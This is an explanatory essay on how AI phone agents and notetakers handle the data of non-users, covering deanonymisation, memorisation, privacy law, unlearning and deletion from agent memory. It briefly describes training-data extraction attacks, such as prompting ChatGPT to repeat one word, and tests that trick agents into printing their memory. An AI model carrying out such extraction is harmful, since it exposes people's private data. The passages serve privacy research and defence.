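Free text can still identify someone after software removes names and addresses. If Ana mentioned living above the bakery, a transcript without her name and street still describes a pregnant tenant who lives above a bakery and whose neighbour is away. Wellyanto and colleagues found that people recognise a friend in an anonymous chat by writing style, personality and biographical facts, most of which remain when software deletes names.

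Language models can now do much of this detective work. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had models guess personal attributes, such as location and income, from Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and anonymising the text first gave little protection. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published without names, to specific publications. Scientists are easier to trace than tenants because their work is online, so a stranger probably couldn't identify Ana from one transcript, though her landlord would recognise her.

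### What a model can repeat

Models sometimes memorise training text and can reproduce it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early language model, could repeat names, phone numbers and email addresses, including some that appeared in only one training document. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually produced other text, and they recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data with about $200 of queries.

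Larger models are more likely to memorise their training data, especially text that appears in it many times. A model may be more likely to memorise Ana's door code than the fact that she is pregnant, because every tenant in the building gives the same code.

Speech recognition models can also leak training data. In a 2022 Google study, Ehsan Amid and colleagues covered a name in a training recording with noise and had the model transcribe it. The model filled in the correct name 11.8% of the time. An attacker would need the rest of the recording, so this is a minor danger to Ana. All these experiments used older models, and developers have since become better at removing duplicates and blocking such outputs. The experiments show that leaks are possible, but not how often they happen in current systems.

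Some researchers, including Mireshghallah, think memorisation gets too much attention. Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection of stored chats. They consider other leaks more pressing. This seems right in Ana's case, since a nosy reviewer or a stolen training file would expose her whole call without any clever prompting.

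Developers can limit memorisation with *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in Ana's call, and *M* the training process. The method guarantees that for any set of outcomes *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ,

where δ is a very small number. If ε is 0.1, including her call can make any outcome at most about 10% more likely, apart from δ. If ε is 2, the factor is 7.4.

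Google's VaultGemma, a small language model released in 2025, was trained with a privacy guarantee of ε = 2 and performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Including one passage in training can multiply the probability of any given result by at most about 7. A six-minute call could fill two passages, which would raise that limit to about 55. The guarantee also doesn't protect a door code that twenty tenants mention.

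### The account holder's opt-out

The option to refuse training is usually an account setting, as it is at Granola, so Ana can't change it or see how it is set. If she persuaded the firm to change it after the call, that would probably protect only later callers.

The account holder has little reason to act on Ana's behalf, since the risk falls on her. According to Mireshghallah and Li, all the major providers of chat assistants used consumers' conversations for training by default in September 2025, but exempted business customers. Even people who had opted out could release a conversation by accident, because at OpenAI and Anthropic, rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down made the whole conversation available for training. If Ana's landlord pasted her email into a personal account and rated the reply, her email could become training data even though he had opted out.

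An old rule about letters bears on whether the repair firm may give her words away at all. In *Pope v. Curll* (1741), an English court held that receiving a letter does not give someone the right to publish it, even if they own the paper. Copyright doesn't usually protect casual speech on the phone, but the distinction between having someone's words and having the right to publish them is sensible. The firm took part in the call through its agent, so it may keep what it needs, tell the vendor that the software mishears door codes, and perhaps supply a clip so that the vendor can fix the fault.

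A licence to use the call in the vendor's other products is more like publishing the letter. If the firm gets a lower price in return, it is selling something that is partly Ana's. Businesses sell what they learn from customers all the time, for example that one tenant in five asks for a visit after four, but selling the recording is different because it contains what Ana herself said.

### What training gains and what it costs

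The best reason to train on calls like Ana's is that agents mishear some accents far more often than others, as tests by Metzger and colleagues showed. Recordings of volunteers reading in a quiet room are a poor substitute for recordings of a worried tenant phoning from a stairwell. The FTC noted that Alexa's recordings of children helped Amazon train the system to understand them, since children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults'. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats reducing bias and supporting linguistic diversity as goals that speakers and developers share.

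The risk to each person is also small. If training exposed one caller in a million, a careless dispatcher would be a far greater risk to Ana. But a vendor that trained on calls from 100 million people would expose about 100 of them, and wouldn't know which ones.

Those tests also weaken the argument from accents, because most of the gaps did not reliably narrow over time, although vendors had collected a great deal of speech by then. More data helps only if the vendor uses it for the callers its system serves worst, and Ana can't require that. She also had no choice about contributing, gets no share of the income, and can't take her contribution back.

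The case for training therefore supports using short clips to correct speech recognition, especially for accents the system mishears, but gives little reason to train a general model on whole transcripts. Those contain far more about Ana's life and do little to help the next caller who shares her accent.

### Ways to train with less

A vendor could train only on conversations in which everyone agreed to it. The best time to ask is at the end of a call, when Ana knows what she has said. In the New York survey, about 40% of patients did not object to the scribe's vendor receiving their data. If a similar share of callers agreed to training, a large vendor would still have plenty of calls, though perhaps too few from groups with reason to be wary.

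Consent is harder to get for meetings if every participant must agree. If each of eight people agrees with probability *p*, independently of the others, all eight agree with probability *p*^8. That is fewer than one meeting in a thousand for *p* = 0.4, and only 43% of meetings even for *p* = 0.9. The vendor could instead use only the speech of those who agreed, if it can separate the voices reliably.

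Recordings from volunteers and paid speakers avoid the consent problem. Mozilla's Common Voice collects sentences that volunteers read aloud. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, funded by large technology companies, pays people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease to record their speech. In an early test, training on its recordings cut the share of words a system misunderstood from 20% to 12%. A vendor that records everyone is less likely to capture enough speech from people with these conditions than from other speakers.

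A cheaper option is synthetic data, such as calls written by a language model and read aloud by other software. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) recommend that developers consider synthetic data before they collect personal data, and replace real data with it afterwards where feasible. Synthetic calls work well for teaching an agent to book repairs but less well for accents, because a synthetic voice can imitate only the accents it was trained on.

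The compromise of training only on the account holder's side suits notetakers, particularly those that record the account holder's microphone separately, better than it suits agents that speak on calls. On Ana's call, that side is the vendor's own agent, so the vendor would learn nothing about human speech from it. Even with a notetaker, the account holder may repeat what a non-user said, for example, "So Ana is pregnant and wants no solvents."

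### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR may still apply after the vendor has deleted Ana's recording and kept only the model. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), this depends on the model. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, even if nothing in them looks like a sentence.

A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, it is very unlikely that someone will extract their personal data directly from the model or that the data will appear in its answers, whether or not anyone was trying to obtain them. Regulators have to consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, so a model open to the public needs more testing than one that only the firm's staff can reach. A model built to mimic a particular person's voice can never count as anonymous.

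The developer has to prove its claim with documents and tests. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks the test covered. If the proof is inadequate, a regulator can conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Training also needs a legal ground, usually legitimate interests. The opinion helps Ana here because the balance of interests depends partly on what she could reasonably expect, and a sentence about training in a privacy policy doesn't settle that. The EDPB also considers whether she gave the data to the developer directly and whether she has any relationship with it, and she has none with the vendor. The vendor could improve its position by replacing names with invented ones, offering an unconditional opt-out before training, and erasing data on request even where the law doesn't require it.

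If training was unlawful, the regulator can impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if proportionate. The opinion distinguishes three situations for later use of the model.

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps personal data in the model and goes on using it | The original breach may make later use unlawful too, depending on the case |
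| Another company, such as the repair firm, uses that model | It should have checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach |
| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR no longer covers the model's operation, and the original breach doesn't affect it |

The last rule is practical, since a model that reveals nothing about Ana poses little danger to her. But a vendor that trains unlawfully and then proves that its model leaks nothing may keep the product and pay only a fine. The rule also doesn't address the complaint that nobody asked Ana's permission.

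The Council's draft would add a rule that, as Cornelißen describes it, allows health data and other sensitive information in a training set only if they are there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The draft would also let people object to any AI processing of their data, but according to ztfr.eu, that right is largely theoretical once a model has finished training.

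### California's rule for service providers

California's Consumer Privacy Act limits what a service provider may do with the data it handles for a business, so the vendor may not use Ana's call however it likes. But the Act's regulations let it use the data internally to build or improve the service it provides, even if the contract doesn't mention this, provided it doesn't use the data to perform services for someone else.

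In an example from the regulations, an email marketing company may study how people respond to one client's messages to improve its service for every client, but it may not use that client's address list to send messages for another. By analogy, the vendor could probably use Ana's call to improve speech recognition for all its customers, but using it to train an unrelated product would be harder to justify. The Act applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so a small repair firm may fall outside it.

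This permission doesn't protect the vendor from a wiretap claim, in which such training can make the vendor a third party. Since 2025, the Act's definition of personal information has also covered information in AI systems that can output it, which brings California closer to the EDPB's view.

### FTC orders against models

The FTC has gone further than most regulators by making companies destroy models. These cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the agency could have won such an order at trial.

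| Company | Data | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Users' photos, used for face recognition | Delete the models |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Children's data, collected without parents' consent | Delete the algorithms built with them |
| Ring (2023) | Videos from home cameras that staff had unlawfully reviewed | Delete the models built with them |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Shoppers' faces | Delete the models and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years |
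| Amazon (2023) | Alexa recordings and location data | Stop using deleted data for new or improved models |

The Rite Aid case is the closest to Ana's situation, because the shoppers had no account and had only walked into a shop. It shows that a regulator can demand, on behalf of non-users, that a company delete a model.

The Alexa settlement is weaker. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) bars Amazon from using a recording to create or improve any model once Amazon has processed the recording's deletion, but lets it keep using models it had already built. A parent who had a child's recordings deleted could therefore keep them out of the next version of Alexa but not the current one.

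The order's definition of voice information includes any individual's voice that Alexa collects, so it covers visitors as well as the owner. But except under the rules on children, Amazon has to delete recordings only when a consumer asks through a mechanism it provides, and a visitor has no Alexa app. The definition also excludes recordings that nobody can reasonably link to other personal information, so Amazon could avoid the restriction by de-identifying them.

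Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but replied that parents could already delete recordings or choose not to keep any, which again gives control to the account holder. A federal court later entered the order, as Fox Business reported in *Amazon agrees to $25M settlement over Alexa unlawfully storing children's voice recordings*. In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that had let owners of some Echo speakers keep their recordings off its servers.

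The FTC concluded from the Alexa and Ring cases that AI developers must not promise customers privacy while planning to use their data for something else. The vendor made Ana no promise, so she would have to rely on the FTC's power over unfair practices, as the case against Rite Aid did.

### Taking one person's data out of a model

The only certain way to remove Ana's call is to retrain the model without it. For a small speech model this may take days, but for a large general model it can cost many millions of dollars, and no developer will do it for one caller.

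*Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes a method that takes less computation because the developer prepares for deletion before training. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove Ana's call, it retrains only the model that used it. This removes the call's influence completely, but 20 small models usually perform worse than one trained on all the data, so the method suits narrow tasks better than general models.

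Most unlearning research on large language models aims at approximate unlearning instead. The developer trains the finished model a little further, so that it becomes worse at producing the unwanted text but keeps its other abilities. This can hide information without removing it. In a 2024 study, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way retained 21% of what they should have forgotten. The figure rose to 83% after the researchers stored the models' parameters with less precision, a routine way to save memory.

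A filter on the model's answers is simpler still. It can block Ana's phone number but will probably miss a reworded mention of her pregnancy, and it does nothing if someone obtains the model without the filter.

All of these methods except the filter need the original data or a record of where the data went. A vendor that deleted Ana's audio after training may no longer know what to unlearn, and keeping the audio for that purpose would create the risk she wanted to avoid. She also couldn't check whether the unlearning had worked. Barnes & Thornburg therefore warns companies that a contractual right to deletion may be unenforceable in practice once a vendor has trained on the data.

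Removing data before training works much better than trying to remove them afterward. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and training on them, so that people can object in time. If the agent told Ana whom to contact and the vendor waited 30 days before training, she could object during that time and the vendor could remove her call by deleting a file.

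## Seeing, correcting and deleting records without an account

An account holder can open a settings page to see what an agent has stored, but Ana has no account, so she has to write to a company and wait for an answer. Suppose she lives in the EU and emails the repair firm on 5 March, two days after the agent's call: "Please send me everything you have about me, and tell me who else has it."

### Whom Ana asks

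Ana should start with the firm, because it is the controller and she knows its name. She doesn't have to mention the GDPR, fill in a form or give a reason. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient wanted his dental records because he was thinking of suing the dentist, and the EU's Court of Justice held that he could have a first copy free of charge. Ana could likewise ask for her transcript in order to use it against her landlord.

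A person can normally make a request through any contact channel the firm offers the public, including its general email address. A note handed to the repairer may not count. If Ana calls back the number the agent used and asks the agent what information the firm holds about her, the firm would be wise to treat that as a formal request, so the agent needs a way to pass it to someone who can answer.

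People can also find out who the vendor is from the firm's reply. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court held that people can ask for the names of the companies that received their data, and that a list of categories such as "IT providers" isn't enough if the controller can name them. In *Pankki S*, also in 2023, it held that a bank customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, though not normally which employees had done so.

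If Ana writes to the vendor directly, it will probably refer her back to the firm. It may do that if it only processes calls for the firm, but it must help the firm answer her. If the vendor also trains models on her call, it is a controller for that use and must reply to her itself. She can save time by sending both companies the same email.

### Proof without a passport

The firm has to be sure it is dealing with Ana. The most likely impostor is someone who knows her, such as the landlord, who has her name, address and phone number, so knowing those details is weak evidence of identity. In a 2019 experiment, James Pavur wrote to about 150 organisations in the name of his fiancée and co-author, Casey Knerr, with her agreement. Of the 83 that held data about her, 24% sent it without verifying who was asking.

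When a woman without an account asks to see, correct or delete the record of a call from a firm's agent, the firm could text a one-time code to the number the agent dialled and ask her to send it back. This requires no new data, and anyone who has that phone could have taken the original call. The check fails if a partner reads her messages, so the firm should take more care when the record contains something like a new address she is hiding from someone. Demanding a scan of her passport would be a mistake because it would give the firm far more information than she gave on the phone. European regulators generally consider copies of identity documents inappropriate for this purpose.

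If the firm has replaced Ana's name with a code, she can give the date and time of the call to help it find her data. The firm does not have to keep her name just in case she writes, but it must accept any details she offers for this purpose.

Her neighbour is much worse off, because the firm recorded only "neighbour away". To show that the note is about her, the neighbour would have to give the firm her name and address, which it never had. Even then, the firm could reply that it can't tell whether she is the right neighbour.

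### Finding her words in other people's files

The firm should be able to find the recording, transcript, summary and customer record by searching for Ana's phone number. It also has to search for the landlord's name and the flat's address, because the agent may have stored what she said under those. It must also ask the vendor and the vendor's model supplier to search their copies.

Records of a meeting are harder to find. If Ana had joined a video call in which her landlord used a notetaker, her words would be in the landlord's account, possibly under "Speaker 3". Speaker labels are unreliable, as the tests on office meetings showed, so she should give the vendor the date, the time and the host's name. The vendor could also search for her voice, but it would have to make a voiceprint of her and compare it with other people's recordings, which is more intrusive than what she is complaining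 about. Unlike a voice search, a text search for "Ana" can find what others said about her after she left.

### The month and what people get

The firm has one month from the day it receives the request, so it must answer by 5 April. It can take two more months if the request is complex, provided it explains the delay within the first month. If it promptly asks for proof of identity, the time limit can pause until she sends it.

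The firm has a month to reply to Ana, but the vendor deletes records after 30 days. If the firm opened her email in the fourth week, the recording might be deleted before anyone looked for it. The firm has to retrieve the file before its deletion date and can keep that copy long enough to reply. It must not delete the file to avoid handing it over. If it finds that it should never have stored the remark about the neighbour, it has to show Ana the remark before deleting it.

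The Commission's proposed GDPR reform, which is still under negotiation, could weaken this right. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, it would let controllers refuse, delay or charge for a request by claiming that it is abusive or excessive, or that the person presumably already knows the answer. A firm could give Ana that last reason, since she knows what she said, but she is asking because she doesn't know what is in the transcript.

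Many requests fail even under the present rules. Jacob Leon Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann, as users of 225 mobile apps, sent access requests to the vendors in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, vendors fulfilled 15% to 53% of the requests, and 19% to 26% of vendors did not reply or could not be reached. People without accounts probably do no better, because vendors' policies and settings, such as Otter's and Granola's, are mostly designed for account holders.

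### What counts as a mistake

The GDPR's rights can apply to notes about a person, because an opinion about someone can be that person's data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, asked the Irish accountancy institute for all his personal data, but it withheld his marked exam script. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The same comment can also be the personal data of whoever wrote it.

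Nowak could not use the right of correction to improve his answers. The CJEU judged accuracy by the record's purpose, and an exam script is supposed to contain the candidate's errors. He could have had the script corrected if the institute had mixed up his pages with someone else's, or if a comment did not reflect what the examiner thought. The court was interpreting the directive that the GDPR replaced, but the GDPR has the same rights and nearly the same definition of personal data.

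A transcript is supposed to record what people said, so it is accurate even if Ana agreed to Tuesday and later wishes she had said Wednesday. If she said "should be all right" and the summary reads "confirmed", she can have the summary corrected. The Court's test is harder to apply to the entry "mood: anxious". An examiner's comment is accurate if it records the examiner's judgement, but no one at the repair firm judged Ana's mood, so the firm would find it hard to defend the entry as an opinion. The simplest answer is to delete it. If the firm insists on keeping it, Ana can ask to add a statement of her own.

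The firm must erase data that it no longer needs or had no legal ground to store. That includes the remark about the neighbour and, unless Ana gave explicit consent, the record of her pregnancy. She can also object to any use based on legitimate interests. The firm must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons that outweigh hers or needs the data for a legal claim. If she objects to marketing, it must always stop. When the firm corrects or deletes data, it must also tell each company that received the data, unless that is impossible or disproportionately difficult.

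### When the transcript belongs to several people

Ana's call is an easy case because the other speaker was a machine. Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR* quotes the Court's wording that a person can have extracts or even whole documents if she needs them to exercise her rights effectively, taking other people's rights into account. An answer like "Yes, that's fine" is unclear without the question, so Ana should get both sides of the conversation. The firm also has no reason to withhold the information about the neighbour, since Ana supplied it.

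A meeting transcript can also contain what colleagues said about their own illnesses or salaries. The controller can't refuse the whole request because of that. It has to identify who would be harmed and how, then try to prevent the harm, for example by blacking out a passage. What the landlord said about Ana after she left the call is her data as well as his. If he said that she never pays on time, she has a strong interest in seeing it, because she may want to prove him wrong. She has no claim to see what he said about his own debts, even if he mentioned them in the next sentence.

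Deletion causes more conflict than access, because it takes something away from the person who keeps the notes. A colleague who relied on a transcript would lose her record of the meeting if every participant could erase his part. A manager who had threatened an employee could also request deletion. The GDPR lets a controller keep data needed for a legal claim, which protects the employee if she is likely to bring one.

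In less serious cases, the account holder usually has an interest in knowing what the group decided and who promised what. She can keep a few lines recording that and delete the audio and Ana's remark about her pregnancy. If someone disputes a promise, she has a good reason to keep the exact words, but only of that exchange.

### California's narrower deletion right

If Ana lived in California and the firm were large enough for the California Consumer Privacy Act to cover it, the firm would have 45 days to answer her, and another 45 if necessary.

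| Ana wants to | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| See her data | All data about her, including what others said and what software inferred | Much the same; the state's attorney general has said that inferences count |
| Correct them | Inaccurate or incomplete data | Inaccurate data |
| Delete them | Data from any source, if a legal reason for deletion applies | Only data the business collected from her |
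| Object | To uses based on legitimate interests | No general right; she can refuse sale and sharing, and limit some uses of sensitive data |

The right to delete covers only information collected "from her", so Ana could ask the firm to delete the door code and the record of her pregnancy, but not the phone number, which came from the landlord. "Mood: anxious" is arguable, since the software produced it from her voice. Her neighbour could not have anything deleted, because everything the firm knows about the neighbour came from Ana. The Act's definition of collecting includes receiving information passively and observing someone's behaviour, so a notetaker's vendor would have a weak argument if it claimed to have collected Ana's speech from the account holder's laptop rather than from her.

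The business can refuse to delete even data that came from her if it needs the data to complete a transaction or for internal uses she would reasonably expect. A vendor acting as a service provider may reply that it can't act on a request sent to it, and she then has to ask the business instead.

California's Delete Act fills part of this gap. Residents can submit a single deletion request through a state website, and data brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026. The requests cover data from any source. A broker is a business that sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. The repair firm isn't a broker, but a vendor that sold facts about callers might be.

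### What remains after a deletion

Even if the firm agrees to delete everything, a database command removes only the entries it names, and copies of the same fact can survive in logs, summaries, search indexes, shared stores and audit records, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026).

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured what information remains after a deletion. They hid invented codes in long chat histories, using sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". There were about 5.6 billion possible codes, too many for a model to guess the right one. The agent stored each history as the original messages, as a list of key facts or as one-sentence summaries. After a deletion, the researchers asked the agent for the code directly, asked what it remembered about the user, and tried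 to trick it into printing its memory.

In tests on 500 histories, when the agent stored only key facts, the share of codes the researchers could extract fell from about 70% to under 30% with both main models. The agent still answered ordinary questions about the user almost as well. The researchers then tested deletion on 50 histories, with these results when the agent kept key facts.

| What the researchers deleted | Codes recovered, Gemma 3 12B | Codes recovered, GPT-4o-mini |
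|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The original message only | 21% | 22% |
| The original, with the summary rewritten from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% |
| The code in every copy | 0% | 0% |
| The code in every copy, replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the original therefore had no measurable effect on the summaries. The figure is about 20% only because most codes had never been included in a summary, and those that had were still there. Every method that reached all the copies worked.

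The test makes deletion easier in one respect, because software can find every copy of XQ7-VIOLET-3829 with an exact search. An exact search could also find Ana's door code, but it could miss a record of her pregnancy, because a summary may say "expecting" instead. Chen and colleagues did not test facts that can be paraphrased.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison with agents that had never seen the secret. After the original message was deleted, one question recovered about two thirds of the secrets from a small open model and none from the comparison agents. The "summary" in this test was a word-for-word copy of the messages, so the rate would probably be lower with a real summary. In another version, the memory held only parts of each secret, in separate records, with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed 62–99% of the secrets.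 Removing or rebuilding every summary made from the deleted message reduced recovery to zero, but the software had a complete record of which summary came from which message, which a vendor may not have.

### Working out a fact that nobody states

If the firm deletes "tenant is pregnant", its memory may still contain clues such as "no paint fumes until after June" and "not Thursday, midwife appointment". In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) created 456 secrets with clues like these and placed them in invented conversations that ran for one to three months.

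Let *D* be the messages that state the secret, and let each set *S* be a smallest combination of other messages from which someone could work it out. A deletion *X* succeeds only if

*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S*.

The firm must delete every message that directly states the pregnancy and at least one message from each combination that reveals it. It could keep the note about fumes if it deleted the midwife appointment, provided the note alone doesn't reveal the pregnancy.

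The researchers tested five memory designs with four current models. When they deleted only the direct statements, a model given the surviving traces could still work out 85–99% of the secrets. They then let a model choose ten more messages to delete from 20 found by a search. Five well-chosen deletions would have been enough for any secret, but 39–76% of the secrets remained recoverable, mainly because the search had missed some of the traces.

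Asking the agent is a poor way to check whether information has been deleted. In one set-up, after this clean-up, the agent worked out the secret from its own search in only 10% of cases, but a model given the remaining traces worked it out in 44%. If Ana rings the firm and the agent's answers don't reveal her pregnancy, the database may still contain clues to it.

These are harsh conditions, since Zhang and colleagues gave every secret eight supporting messages and passed the remaining messages directly to the model. A six-minute call leaves fewer traces. But a tenant who has dealt with the same agent for years might have left more than any reasonable search would find. This is a strong argument for expiry dates, which remove traces without anyone having to recognise them.

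Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agent memory and found that only 66 addressed forgetting. They also point out that forgetting can conflict with audit trails. A log that nobody can alter is good evidence of what an agent did, but if it contains Ana's words, nobody can delete them. The firm can avoid this by logging only that it deleted record 8213 on 2 April. It can also use that entry to see what to delete again if it restores an old backup.

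### When a court forbids deletion

A company that faces a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence, even if someone has asked the company to delete it. Otter presumably has to keep some recordings that Justin Brewer wants it to destroy, because his own case depends on them.

The largest known court order to preserve AI conversations came in May 2025, when Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, told OpenAI to keep the output logs it would otherwise delete. These included conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted to see whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The order covered consumer accounts and much of the traffic from businesses that build on OpenAI's models, but not its enterprise and education customers. OpenAI objected that the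 order broke its privacy promises. A user tried to intervene on privacy grounds and failed.

In October 2025 the judge approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations. Logs already saved stayed available for the lawsuit, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts the publishers had identified. The next month she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

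None of this was about non-users, but many of those conversations must have included emails, transcripts and stories about other people. If Ana's landlord had pasted her message into ChatGPT that summer and deleted the chat the same day, OpenAI might have kept it for months because of a dispute over newspaper articles, and neither Ana nor the landlord could have prevented that. Removing the landlord's name later might not have hidden Ana's identity.

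A company shouldn't be able to destroy evidence a court needs by citing other people's privacy, but it can preserve a record without using it. A vendor can move the preserved copies to a separate store that the agent can't search and only the legal team can open, then delete them when the case ends. The GDPR has a similar tool called restriction, which lets a controller store data but use it only for a few purposes, such as legal claims. Until a hold ends, the vendor could honestly tell Ana, "We have removed your call from our systems, but a court requires us to keep one copy."

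### The smallest record that honours an objection

Suppose Ana asks the firm to delete everything and never let an AI phone her again. The firm still needs to keep an entry for her on its do-not-call list, because the landlord will give it her number again with the next repair.

The firm can store the number as a hash instead of in readable form. A hash is a string of characters that is always the same for the same number, so software can compare hashes before each call. An ordinary hash gives little protection, because a single graphics card can try all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers within seconds. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so someone who steals the list can't reverse it without also stealing the key.

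The entry needs three fields: the keyed hash, what Ana objected to, and the date. For the objection, "No calls by AI; staff may phone about repairs" is better than "do not call", since she would want to hear about a gas leak. Her name, address and reasons should not be on the list, and the firm may use the list only to decide whether to call.

The firm should keep the entry for as long as it might otherwise phone her. American telemarketing rules require companies to honour such requests for at least five years. If Ana gives up her number, its next owner will at worst get a call from a human dispatcher.
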